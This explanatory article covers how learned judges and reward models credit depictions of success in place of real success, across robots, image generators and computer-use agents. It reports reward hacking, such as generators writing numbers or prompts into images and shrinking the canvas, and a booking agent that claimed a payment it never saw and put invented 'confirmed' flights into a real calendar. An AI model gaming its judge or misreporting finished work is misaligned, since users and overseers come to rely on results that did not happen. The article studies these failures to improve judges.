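# Learned judges that reward pictures of success instead of success itself

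## What a learned judge sees, and how a depiction can pass for success

A learned judge is a trained model that decides or scores whether a machine has done its task. Developers of robots, image generators and computer-use agents (programs that work a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard) rely on such judges because paying people to check every attempt is expensive, and it is hard to write a program by hand that correctly recognizes, for example, an open drawer. A judge works from evidence, usually images and text, and some of that evidence may be a depiction, meaning a picture, screen image, written text or report that represents the goal state without being it. A judge can give credit for a depiction as if it were the goal itself.

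OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known case in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead held its empty hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position and fooled the human raters. In the training method, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watches two clips of one to two seconds each and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict those choices. This learned judge is usually called a reward model. If its predicted rewards add up to r₁ for one clip and r₂ for the other, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). The policy, meaning the model that acts, then trains to maximize the predicted reward. Nobody checks whether the hand is holding anything, so the appearance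 of a grasp can be rewarded. DeepMind (2020) later cited the case as an example of how human feedback can make a reward model inaccurate.

Models have since taken over much of the rating. Researchers call what the robot did reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a judge or reward function without doing what the designer wanted the score to measure. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, uses the term in about this sense and lists the hovering claw among its early examples. Formal definitions are stricter. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as optimizing an imperfect proxy reward and thereby doing poorly on the true reward. They also proved that immunity is close to impossible, since over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true reward are safe from hacking only if one of the two is constant.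 *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and says hacking has occurred once optimization leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The hovering claw fits this definition badly if the base policy is an untrained arm, which grasps almost nothing and could hardly do worse. The looser sense is the useful one for someone deciding whether to trust a verdict.

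### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge compares a picture with a sentence. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned images, turns an image into one vector and a sentence into another. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, or their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on such scores, with prompts as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A human rater judged the success rate to be 100% on five of eight tasks, including doing the splits, and 0% on standing on one leg and on crossing the arms. Developers still train image generators with CLIP scores, which are one of five rewards in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026). But as *ReCAST* (2026) points out, these similarities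 bunch together in a narrow positive band, so a developer who wants a yes-or-no verdict has to choose a cutoff even though the scores for success and failure may lie close together.

A success classifier takes images and no text, because its training examples already define the task. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), a user supplies example images labelled as success or failure, a network learns to tell them apart, and the logarithm of its probability of success can serve as the robot's reward. Labelling can be quick. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator steered the robot through the task and clicked a button on success, which labelled those images 1 and the rest 0. For some tasks the team recorded extra examples of false positives and false negatives. *PAKT* (2026)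 follows the same approach, with a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks. Each classifier takes wrist-camera images, and the reward is 1 if its output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Such a classifier learns whatever separates the successes from the failures in its training images, which may not be whether the peg is in the hole.

The third design uses a vision-language model (VLM) that can answer in text. The model receives images or video with the task description and returns a verdict or a grade. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a small VLM 16 frames of a robot's attempt, ask whether the robot carried out the instruction, and count the attempt as a success if the model's probability for the word "yes" exceeds a threshold. *RoboReward* (2026) uses grades from 1 to 5. For computer tasks, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents a judge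 that scores a whole trajectory, the record of one attempt, against a rubric that a language model wrote.

Developers often fine-tune a VLM on labelled attempts, as *RoboJev* (2026) does for robots. However, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested thirteen judges on 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen sources, and all five judges that developers had fine-tuned to detect failures scored below the general models they started from, two of them only slightly.

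### When a better judge helps, and when none can

Let s be the state of the world or the computer, including anything the agent has written, and let g be the goal. The judge receives only an observation o = f(s), where f stands for everything between the world and the judge's input, such as where the camera stands, how sharp the image is, and which window is on top. True success, R*(s, g), is 1 if the goal state holds and 0 if it doesn't. Judged success is R(o, g). For a judge of whole trajectories, s and o become sequences. A false success is a case where R(o, g) = 1 and R*(s, g) = 0, and it can happen in two different ways.

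Sometimes a learned judge gets the outcome wrong even though the observation contains the detail that settles it. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to pick up grapes and put them in a box. Its jaws never closed. The grapes look held from camera 1, but cameras 2 and 3 show them still lying on the table. The VLM received all three views and labeled the attempt a success. A better judge would have caught this, and simple changes can make a judge somewhat better. The same researchers tried cropping the images to the region that settles the outcome. This added no new visual information, but it raised the strongest model's mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797 (guessing earns 0.50).

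Without cameras 2 and 3, grapes between the jaws and grapes on the table behind them may produce the same picture. Two states, s₁ and s₂, then have f(s₁) = f(s₂) = o, while R*(s₁, g) = 1 and R*(s₂, g) = 0. R(o, g) is a single value, so it is wrong about one of them. A larger model, more training or a stricter threshold won't fix this, because they all change R and the problem is in f. New evidence helps, such as a second camera, a force sensor in the gripper or, on a computer, a look at the file itself. OpenAI used this kind of remedy for the hovering hand, drawing thick white lines into the scene so that the raters could estimate depth.

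Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does in this situation. In their example, an assistant installs software and a person rates it from the log. The assistant can discard error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a second package, either the assistant never tried to install it or the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the best-scoring policy is to hide errors. They also prove a result for deterministic observations. If a policy maximizes the rater's score but not the true reward, then compared with a truly optimal policy, it must make the rater overestimate it more, give up real reward to make a good impression, or both.

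They also describe a way out of this problem, which they call unrealistic: a perfect reasoner who knew exactly which policy was acting would rate that policy correctly on average. When an observation is ambiguous, a judge relies on how often such observations come with success, and that rate depends on the policy. Suppose that today's agent has really succeeded in 95 of every 100 attempts that end with a tidy screen. Accepting tidy screens is then usually right. If the agent is trained on the judge's verdicts, that share could fall to 10 in 100 while the screens and the judge stay the same.

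*Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) makes this point about computer tasks in terms of information. If the part of the state that decides success is off screen, such as in a closed mail folder, the screenshot adds no information about success beyond what the visible pane contains. This is true almost by definition, because the screenshot is a rendering of the pane. Screenshots can still be useful because the pane can correlate with success, as the tidy screen did, but the correlation lasts only while the agent keeps the same habits.

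Image resolution can determine which of the two failures occurs. In a spreadsheet case from *OpenComputer* (2026), an agent typed "alpha beta" into one cell when the task called for two adjacent cells. At full size, the grid lines in the screenshot may reveal the mistake. If the screenshot is shrunk until the lines disappear, no judge can detect the mistake from that image. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all such cases as compression, in which different behaviors end up with the same score. That is correct, but someone repairing a judge also needs to know whether f mapped two states to the same observation or R gave two different observations the same score.

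### Pictures, words and reports

Depictions come in several forms. The hovering hand used its own body to depict a grasp, and a photograph of an open drawer in front of the camera would be a cruder depiction. Written words can also depict success, whether as a "saved" message on a screen or as text drawn into an image, which some visual reward models have credited. Another form is the agent's own report that it has finished. According to *Task-State Governance* (2026), agents frequently report success too early, as if declaring a task complete would complete it. A report is the easiest depiction to produce, since the agent only has to write a sentence in a record that the judge will read.

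*VeriCUA* (2026) distinguishes three sources of evidence: the trajectory (which includes the agent's actions and reasoning), the machine's current screen, and the persisted state (files, databases and stored settings). If the task was to save a file, only the persisted state contains the goal state. A recorded screenshot and a final message claiming success are both part of the trajectory.

Many false successes are perception errors that involve no depiction. *RoboReward* shows a VLM giving 5 out of 5 to a robot that missed the handle and left the drawer shut. In an episode that Navasardyan and colleagues examined, an apple fell on its way to a bowl, and the model's reasoning described it as clearly inside the bowl, which was empty in every later frame. A rough test for a depiction is whether removing something from the scene, such as a caption or a hand in front of the object, should also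 remove the false success. The shut drawer video has nothing to remove. The distinction isn't always clear, though. *RoboReward* also includes a 5 out of 5 for a robot that held a toy above a towel instead of putting it down, and from straight overhead that pose would look much like a toy on a towel.

Doing the right thing to the wrong object is a separate problem. In *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), an agent chose the wrong tier of Chrome's safety setting and the judge passed it. A grounding check tests whether the evidence for success comes from the goal state or from a depiction of it. It could miss this error because the agent really did change the setting.

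### Two ways of being wrong

Judges also reject real successes. In another case from *Interactive Reward Agent*, the task was to put a video player into full-screen mode. The judge scored the attempt zero because it took visible playback controls as proof that the video was still in a window. The benchmark's own check compared the window's size with the screen's.

So a judge has two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it accepts as successes. The false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects. Guo and colleagues labelled 40 robot attempts by hand and compared the labels with their VLM's direct yes-or-no answers:

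| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Attempt failed | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The false positive rate is 8/18, or 44%, and the false negative rate is 7/22, or 32%. Because there were only 18 failures, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds. Training a policy on the 23 accepted attempts would mean training it on 8 failures. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, which cut the false positives substantially. A stricter threshold also tends to reject more real successes.

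A single accuracy figure can hide all of this. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, Navasardyan and colleagues found that one specialist judge, RoboFAC-7B, rejected all 30 failures (a false positive rate of zero) and 28 of the 30 successes (a false negative rate of 93%). Its developers had reported 80.6% accuracy, but about 80% of the attempts in their test set were failures, so rejecting everything would have scored nearly as well. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. The judge in the table has a balanced accuracy of 0.62. The best of the thirteen judges in *FailBench* averaged 0.77, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on contact between parts.

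Both rates also depend on who decides what happened. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, human annotators labelled attempts, then reviewed their labels after reading the judge's reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, nearly all from success to failure, and the measured false negative rate fell from 0.62 to 0.35. Part of that drop surely came from annotators noticing failures they had missed, but part may have come from their deferring to a confident explanation, and the two rates alone aren't enough to separate these effects.

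## Find the weak points: pictures and written words that visual reward models credited

Image generators give the clearest cases because the policy makes everything the judge evaluates. The goal is itself a picture with certain contents, such as six turtles. Painting the word "six" above some turtles only depicts the number. Two research groups have observed a model learning to do this during training.

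### Eight turtles and the word "sixx"

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Their method treats each of the 50 steps as an action and gives one reward, r, for the finished picture. In its simplest form, training moves the model's parameters in the direction

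r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c),

where c is the prompt, x₀ is the finished picture and p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) is the probability of each step that the model took. Steps that led to a high score become more likely. How the picture earned its score doesn't enter into the formula.

To produce the score, LLaVA, an open VLM, answered the question "what is happening in this image?", and a text-comparison measure called BERTScore then rated how well the answer covered the prompt. Black and colleagues used the recall version of BERTScore, which matches each word of the prompt against the answer and largely ignores the rest of the answer. This helped with prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", where the original model had never succeeded.

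On prompts of the form "n animals", the generator began to write text into its pictures that loosely resembled the requested number. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA took the writing for the count, evidently despite the garbled spelling, so the score could rise while the number of turtles stayed wrong. If a judge can't reliably tell six turtles from eight, a generator gains much more reward by writing the right number than by drawing that many turtles. LLaVA may have been such a judge, but Black and colleagues don't report erasing the words and asking again, which would have settled it. They also don't say how often the writing appeared.

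They did not change the judge. For the pictures they presented, they looked through each model's saved versions and picked the last one from before it began to deteriorate. A common alternative is to penalize the model for drifting too far from its original behavior, but they cite evidence that this may do no more than stopping early. Both approaches limit how far the model can exploit the judge, but neither makes the judge better at counting. Stopping early by hand also requires a person who can see the fault. Two extra turtles in a picture are easy to spot, but faults are much harder to see in most of the tasks for which people want an automatic judge.

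This training also had a side effect that may be a milder case of the same problem. Nearly all of the pictures became more cartoon-like, although nobody had asked for cartoons. Black and colleagues offer two explanations. Animals riding bicycles are probably more common in illustrations than in photographs, so the generator may have been reproducing a pattern from its earlier training data. Or LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily, in which case the training pushed the generator toward pictures that LLaVA could recognize.

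### The prompt, drawn as text

The second case involves vector graphics, which are drawings stored as code. An SVG file lists shapes, paths and colors, and a separate program turns the list into a picture. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, gave captions to a language model, Qwen3-8B, and had it write SVG code for each one. One of their rewards was the CLIP score described earlier. For each caption the model wrote a group of drawings, and the training signal for drawing i was

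Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G,

its own reward minus the group's average. So if one drawing in the group outscores the others because it contains lettering, training favors lettering from then on.

SVG has a command for placing text, and the model learned to use it to print the prompt across the picture. This raised the CLIP score because a picture of a sentence lies close to the sentence itself in CLIP's embedding space. Rodriguez and colleagues call the behavior common in their text-to-drawing experiments. Printing the prompt was much easier for this model, which could produce all of it, correctly spelled, with one line of code, than for Stable Diffusion, which has to form letters from noise.

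Rodriguez and colleagues stripped out text elements and related elements that spell out the prompt before rendering, and they added a larger VLM to the mix of rewards. Stripping these elements stops the model from using them to earn reward, but it also removes lettering that belongs in the drawing, such as the word on a stop sign. A model could in principle still draw letters as plain outlines. Adding the VLM makes the total score depend less on CLIP, but the VLM can also read text. They give no before-and-after figures for either change, and elsewhere they write that a smaller VLM supplied the whole reward, so it is hard to say which change helped.

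Their final results suggest that CLIP scores rise only slightly when drawings improve. For a model trained on icon captions, the average CLIP score on icons rose from 30.09 to 30.28. When a VLM graded the same kind of drawings for accuracy on a five-point scale, the average rose from 3.77 to 4.13. That grader comes from the same family of models as the VLMs used in the reward, so part of the gain could come from learning to produce drawings that this family rates highly.

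The same project had another exploit, which involved no written words. In a different task, the model received an image and had to reproduce it in SVG code, and the reward compared the two pictures. The model began to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit. The renderer therefore produced a tiny picture, and the pipeline shrank the original image to match. Both lost almost all their detail, so they looked nearly identical. In the terms of the previous section, the policy had gained control of f, the process that turns the true state into what the judge sees. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the original image's size. Anyone who builds a judge should list the settings like this that the policy can change, such as the window size, the zoom level or the angle of a wrist camera.

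### Why a label can pass for the thing

Both of the lettering cases go back to how CLIP learns. In training, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N captions and turns each into a vector. Write sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity of image i and caption j. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ],

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates close scores, and a mirror-image term does the same for each caption. The loss falls whenever an image lies closer to its own caption than to the others. A photo of a dog usually comes with a caption that mentions a dog. So does a photo of a gate with a sign that reads "dog". Training therefore pulls both toward the same words. Reading is a very good strategy for this game, since captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, and nothing in the loss asks the model to keep the animal and the word apart.

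*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes a single unit in CLIP that responds both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". As a result, adding text to a picture can change how CLIP labels it, which researchers call a typographic attack. The Decoder reported that CLIP labeled an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog with the word "pizza" in the picture as a pizza. With a few dollar signs over a poodle, CLIP labeled it a piggy bank. In another example from Goh's paper, the word "iPod" appears eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

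CLIP calculated those percentages by comparing candidate labels against one another, and none of the leading candidates was "a meerkat with writing on it". CLIP might have scored that label highest if it had been an option. But a CLIP reward usually compares the picture with just one sentence, the goal. Lettering that moves the picture toward that sentence raises the score, whether or not a more accurate description exists.

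LLaVA inherits some of this weakness because it processes pictures with an image encoder from CLIP, then passes the result to a language model. The language model could in principle distinguish a written word from what the word describes, but it failed to do so with the turtles.

### How much of the habit remains

Newer VLMs resist simple labels much better. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested four of them on three collections of images with misleading text added. SCAM has plain wrong labels, some added digitally and some photographed in real scenes. SceneTAP has text whose wording and position are chosen to fit the scene. In SELF, a VLM writes misleading text to suit the image. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with the misleading text in place. The CLIP row is calculated from the gains Lu and colleagues report for an earlier defense.

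| Model | SCAM, digital | SCAM, photographed | SceneTAP | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 42.9 | 66.3 | 44.0 | 32.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 67.6 | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 86.8 | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.2 | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

A sticker that says "iPod" would be unlikely to fool GPT-4.1-mini, but the same model got nearly half of the SELF questions wrong. The three open VLMs did worse on SELF than the older CLIP model, possibly because models that read better are more easily misled by well-chosen false text. In a mixed sample of 600 images from the three collections, two of the open models averaged 88.92% accuracy on the clean versions and 57.08% on the altered ones, so the added text accounts for most of the errors on altered images, but not all of them.

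Lu and colleagues also found that the text's meaning matters more than its appearance. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or fading the text, or changing its font, raised the average only from 57.08% to 64.64%. Changing or removing its meaning, for instance by replacing the word with gibberish, raised it to 86.57%, close to the clean figure. In a second experiment with 1,810 image-question pairs, they replaced the misleading words with others that were either relevant or irrelevant to the question. Irrelevant words had little influence, even when they described something in the picture. If the question is about the color of a cloth, a written color can change the answer, but the name of another object in the room usually won't.

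This is a particular problem for judges because a judge's question names the goal, so text that names the goal is always relevant to the question. In the two training cases above, the policy received the judge's reference sentence as its own prompt, and in the SVG case it only had to copy that sentence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 71.9% and 17.1% on the two harder collections, is also the smaller VLM that Rodriguez and colleagues describe as a source of reward.

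All four VLMs date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 may well do better, as the gap between GPT-4.1-mini and the open models suggests. However, a training run can call its reward model millions of times, which gives developers a reason to choose small, cheap models. The attacks in these collections are also fixed in advance, while a policy under training can try thousands of wordings and keep whichever scores best.

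### Comparing pictures with pictures

One way to avoid the reading problem is to use a judge trained without text. If the task comes with a target image, an image encoder trained without captions, such as DINO, can be used to compare the result with the target. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Visual-ERM* on tasks where a model is shown a chart or table and writes code to reproduce it. In one example, DINO gave a similarity above 0.99 to a chart with a wrong color bar, misplaced bubbles and errors on the vertical axis. DINO's training makes it less sensitive to small shifts and changes of scale, which helps it recognize a cat anywhere in a picture, but a small shift in a chart can change the number a point represents.

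They then trained the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, with different rewards. Besides DINO they tried TEDS, a rule that compares the written table with the correct one and never looks at the rendered result, and their own Visual-ERM. This is a VLM fine-tuned to look at both pictures and list the differences, each with a severity. If S is the sum of the severities for one attempt, its reward is roughly 1 − S/S_max, where S_max is the largest sum in the batch, plus a point if the code renders at all. These are the average benchmark scores after training:

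| Reward used in training | Charts | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.6 | 76.8 |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| TEDS | – | 74.8 |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 |

Liu and colleagues' chart results don't support their harsh conclusion that the gains from older rewards, including DINO, are illusory. DINO improved chart performance by 6.5 points, compared with 8.4 for Visual-ERM, presumably because a badly wrong chart looks wrong overall. On tables, where nearly everything depends on exact characters and their positions, DINO made the model much worse than it had been before training. The same judge can therefore help with one task and do harm on another that looks similar, and the developer can't tell which is happening from the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues found that the DINO reward rose quickly and then leveled off during chart training, which fits reward hacking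 but would also fit a model that had learned what it could from a coarse signal.

Visual-ERM also makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether a model can find the differences between two pictures. Visual-ERM scored 42.1 out of 100 on a strict measure that accounts for both missed differences and false alarms. That was the best result among the models they tested, slightly ahead of Gemini-3-Flash at 40.6.

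Comparison with a target image can be fooled by depictions in the physical world, although none of the errors in these charts and tables is a depiction. If a robot's reward is the similarity between its camera image and a photo of the finished task, a print of that photo held squarely in front of the camera would earn nearly the maximum reward.

### A photograph of the detergent

The closest experiment to this comes from robot control. In *PointVLA*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a two-armed robot pick up laundry detergent from a conveyor belt and pack it into a box. They then replaced the detergent on the belt with a screen showing a photo of it. The difference was obvious from the side, but from the camera above the belt the photo looked very much like real detergent.

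OpenVLA and DexVLA, two policies that work from ordinary color images, reached for the photo. DexVLA kept closing its gripper on nothing and starting again. PointVLA is DexVLA with an added point cloud, a set of measured 3D positions on the surfaces in view. It didn't reach, because the measurements showed empty space where the detergent should have been. The 3D input is the main difference between DexVLA and PointVLA, so comparing them isolates its effect fairly well. In a second test, Li and colleagues raised a piece of bread by putting 52 millimeters of foam under it instead of the 3 millimeters used in training. The image-only policies tried to grasp the bread at the old height, while PointVLA adjusted.

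These systems are policies, so their mistakes are not errors of judging. DexVLA did not have to determine whether there was any detergent on the belt. It had learned to reach when the camera image looked a certain way, probably without any training examples in which reaching was wrong. The result still shows a perceptual weakness that a judge working from the same images may share. Li and colleagues don't report the number of trials, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

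The repeated grasping also matters as evidence. The photo and the detergent may be nearly impossible to tell apart in a single frame from the overhead camera, but a judge that watches the whole attempt could notice the gripper closing on nothing several times in a row.

### Virtual objects in real rooms

Augmented reality (AR) software draws virtual objects into a live view of a real room, which lets researchers ask a VLM more directly whether something is there. In *Advancing the Understanding and Evaluation of AR-Generated Scenes*, Duan, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) collected 298 AR images and 20 ordinary ones. They sorted the AR images by difficulty, from glowing or crudely drawn objects to well-rendered ones with correct shadows and sizes. They then showed the images to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one of two prompts. The general prompt asked what was happening in the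 image, while the direct prompt asked whether it contained virtual content and, if so, which objects were virtual and why.

With the general prompt, GPT-4o recognized 71.4% of the easy scenes as containing something virtual and only 11.4% of the hard ones. That prompt didn't ask whether anything was virtual, so a model that described an apple on a table without calling it virtual hadn't necessarily taken it for a real one. The direct prompt did ask, and Gemini's rate over all the scenes rose from 61.4% to 93.3%. Even with the direct prompt, some virtual objects were mistaken for real ones. GPT-4o took a virtual exit sign above a door for a real sign that somebody had put in an odd place. It correctly called the sign virtual when a square marker of the kind that augmented-reality software uses was also in view.

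Judges usually receive a question that resembles the general prompt. "Is the pot on the stove?" prompts the model to look for a pot, but not to check whether the pot is really there, so a model may be able to spot a depiction and still not mention it. Adding a direct question is easy, but suspicion can also cause false alarms. In the same study, five volunteers answered the direct question and beat the best model by 8.1 percentage points at recognizing the hard scenes, but each of them also called between one and eight of the ordinary images virtual. The three models made no such mistakes, but with only 20 ordinary images, a model with a 14% false alarm rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making none.

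These models date from 2024, and their successors are much more capable. A virtual pot in a still image is also an imperfect substitute for a photograph propped up in front of a camera. The photograph has edges, reflections and a surface that stays flat when the camera moves, and some of those clues would make it easier to detect.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for written words is good. The behavior emerged in training, without anyone planting it, in two projects that used different generators and different judges. CLIP's training explains why it works, but there is no measurement of how often it happens.

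The evidence about photographs is indirect. Li and colleagues tested policies, and Duan and colleagues asked VLMs to describe scenes. Neither group tested how a reward model judges a photo of a finished task, or trained a policy that could have exploited such a photo. An easy first test would be to place a tablet showing a photo of the completed task in front of the robot's camera while the real task is still undone, then ask the judge whether the robot succeeded. Repeating the test with the tablet switched off would show how many of the false successes were due to the photo.

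Part of the difference between the two may come from what each system can show its judge. An image generator controls every pixel the judge receives, so it can write a word without any props. A robot arm can only use what is within reach, which rarely includes a photo of the finished task. In the hovering-hand case, the robot used its own hand, which is always available. A computer-use agent is closer to the image generator, because it can open a window, display any image and type any text on the screen that the judge will see.

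## Find the weak points: computer tasks that looked finished and were not

A computer-use agent can mislead a judge without faking a result, because the screen is only a depiction of the machine's state. When an agent types a formula into a spreadsheet, the program changes a copy of the document in memory and displays that copy. The file on disk stays the same until the program saves the changes, so the screen can show a finished spreadsheet while the file still holds the old one. Similarly, a web page can show an order or a message that the server never received.

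### Work that never reached the file

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples based on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents use ordinary desktop programs and a script then inspects the result. One agent types the correct formula into LibreOffice Calc but closes the window before saving the file. Another edits a picture in GIMP but never exports it to the file the task named. A third adds a bookmark in Chrome that doesn't persist. Each attempt looks right in every frame, but the script fails all three. Suh and colleagues offer these as illustrations and don't count how often such failures occur.

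Even a careful agent can easily get the GIMP task wrong. GIMP's save command writes only its own project format, so pressing Ctrl+S leaves the requested JPEG unchanged.

A judge that sees the whole attempt may find a clue to whether the document was saved. Many programs mark unsaved changes with an asterisk in the title bar, and if the log of keystrokes and clicks contains no save command, probably nothing reached the file. A save command in the log is weaker evidence of a successful save, because the program may close before it finishes writing. Without any clue, the saved and unsaved documents look the same to the judge. In that case, training on the judge's verdicts would make the problem worse, because the agent gets no extra reward for saving and skipping the save takes one step fewer.

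A small hand check by the same team gives a rough idea of how often failures don't show on screen. One annotator reviewed 19 OSWorld attempts that a judge with access to the machine's files had rejected, and confirmed that 16 had failed. In 10 of these, the screenshots showed the problem at some point. In the other 6, the whole failure happened inside a script, and a separate judge that relied on screenshots misplaced the point of failure every time. With only 16 failures, the true share of invisible ones could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths. Suh and colleagues also left out failures caused by a missing software library, the most common kind, which their screenshot judge can't detect either. But their system favors scripts over clicking, so an agent that uses only mouse and keyboard would probably have fewer invisible failures.

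### When another window covers the result

Sometimes the judge was wrong because the result was hidden from view. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 181 tasks for Windows programs such as Excel, Word and Thunderbird. About 78% of the tasks need more than one program, so the agent often has to switch windows. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-Plus, grades the final result and an average of five checkpoints per task, such as whether the agent saved a cropped photo under a new name. The judge gave false positives when the actions looked successful in the history but another window covered the actual result, and false negatives when the agent had achieved the result but then minimized or covered it.

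Even so, this judge agreed with people very well. Two annotators graded 100 attempts with 518 checkpoints, and the team compared their consensus with the judge's verdicts using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the two sides agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge reached 0.87 on checkpoints and 0.83 on final results. Li and colleagues don't give a false positive rate, but κ limits how high it could be. Suppose that 20 of the 100 attempts succeeded, which is roughly the best agent's success rate on the benchmark. A κ of 0.83 would then leave room for only about six wrong verdicts on final results. If all six were accepted failures, the false positive rate would be about 8%.

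This is good evidence that a fairly recent VLM can grade computer tasks when the questions are concrete. However, the annotators worked from the same recorded attempts as the judge. If a document looked saved but wasn't, they and the judge could agree on the wrong answer, and their agreement would count in the judge's favor. The audit therefore tests R, the judge's reading of what it sees, but not f.

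Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, gave their judges much less to work with: the task description and the final screenshot. They wrote 30 tasks for each of 42 built-in macOS programs, or 1,260 in all, and had three agents attempt them. People labelled the outcomes. Five VLMs then decided whether each task was done, with these accuracies:

| Judge | OpenAI Operator | Anthropic's agent | UI-TARS |
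|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 69% | 64% |
| InternVL 2-8B | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 56% | 61% | 52% |

Sumyk and Kosovan call these results consistently high, but that is generous because random guessing would score 50%. Many of the tasks also suit a judge that sees only one screenshot. For example, switching the computer to dark mode changes the whole screen. But all five models are now old, and nobody ran the same judges with more screenshots, so it's hard to say how much of the error comes from the missing screenshots. The results also don't separate false positives from false negatives.

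The judges' feedback was still useful. When a judge rejected an attempt, the agent received the judge's reasons and tried once more, and success rates rose by a relative 27% on average. But when a judge accepts a failed attempt, the agent doesn't try again, and the user receives the failure as finished work.

### A booking that nobody confirmed

An agent can also write that it has succeeded without making the screen show it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The agent had to book a flight on a travel site and add the flights to the user's calendar.

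The agent clicked the Pay button on the payment page. The browser tool's response included an instruction to take a snapshot to see any changes, but the agent only waited. It then said it could see a message confirming the payment, although no tool output had shown one. The next snapshot still showed the payment form with its Pay button. The agent clicked something else, skipped the snapshot again, and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two events in a real Google Calendar, with a reservation number, flight numbers, times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

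Baek and colleagues don't report how their judge scored this run, but the calendar entries would make it hard to score. A program that reads the calendar would correctly find that the agent had added two flights, but those entries are only the agent's depiction of a booking. A state check can therefore also credit a depiction if it reads the calendar when it should read the airline's records. Someone who shares the calendar might also plan around the flights.

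Other runs of the same task show more ways that false reports can enter the record. One agent couldn't open the booking site, decided that it must be in a test environment, and set out to create "mock reservation details" and add the flights to the calendar. In another run, the agent wrote that it had paid but couldn't find a confirmed itinerary. The language model playing the user replied that it could see the reservation and invented a confirmation number and flight times. The run continued on that basis. A judge that ignored everything the agent wrote could still have accepted the user's message as evidence.

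In another case from the same exercise, the judge caught a missing attachment. An agent had to send a new employee a welcome email with the company handbook attached. The email mentioned an attachment but had none. The judge looked at the command that sent the email, found no attachment, and marked that requirement as unmet. Across a sample of runs, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of the individual requirements in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Most of the requirements were narrow factual questions, which probably helped. The agents also met most of the requirements, and this uneven mix of cases makes the percentages look better than they are, as it does for RoboFAC-7B's reported accuracy.

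### How often judges accept failures

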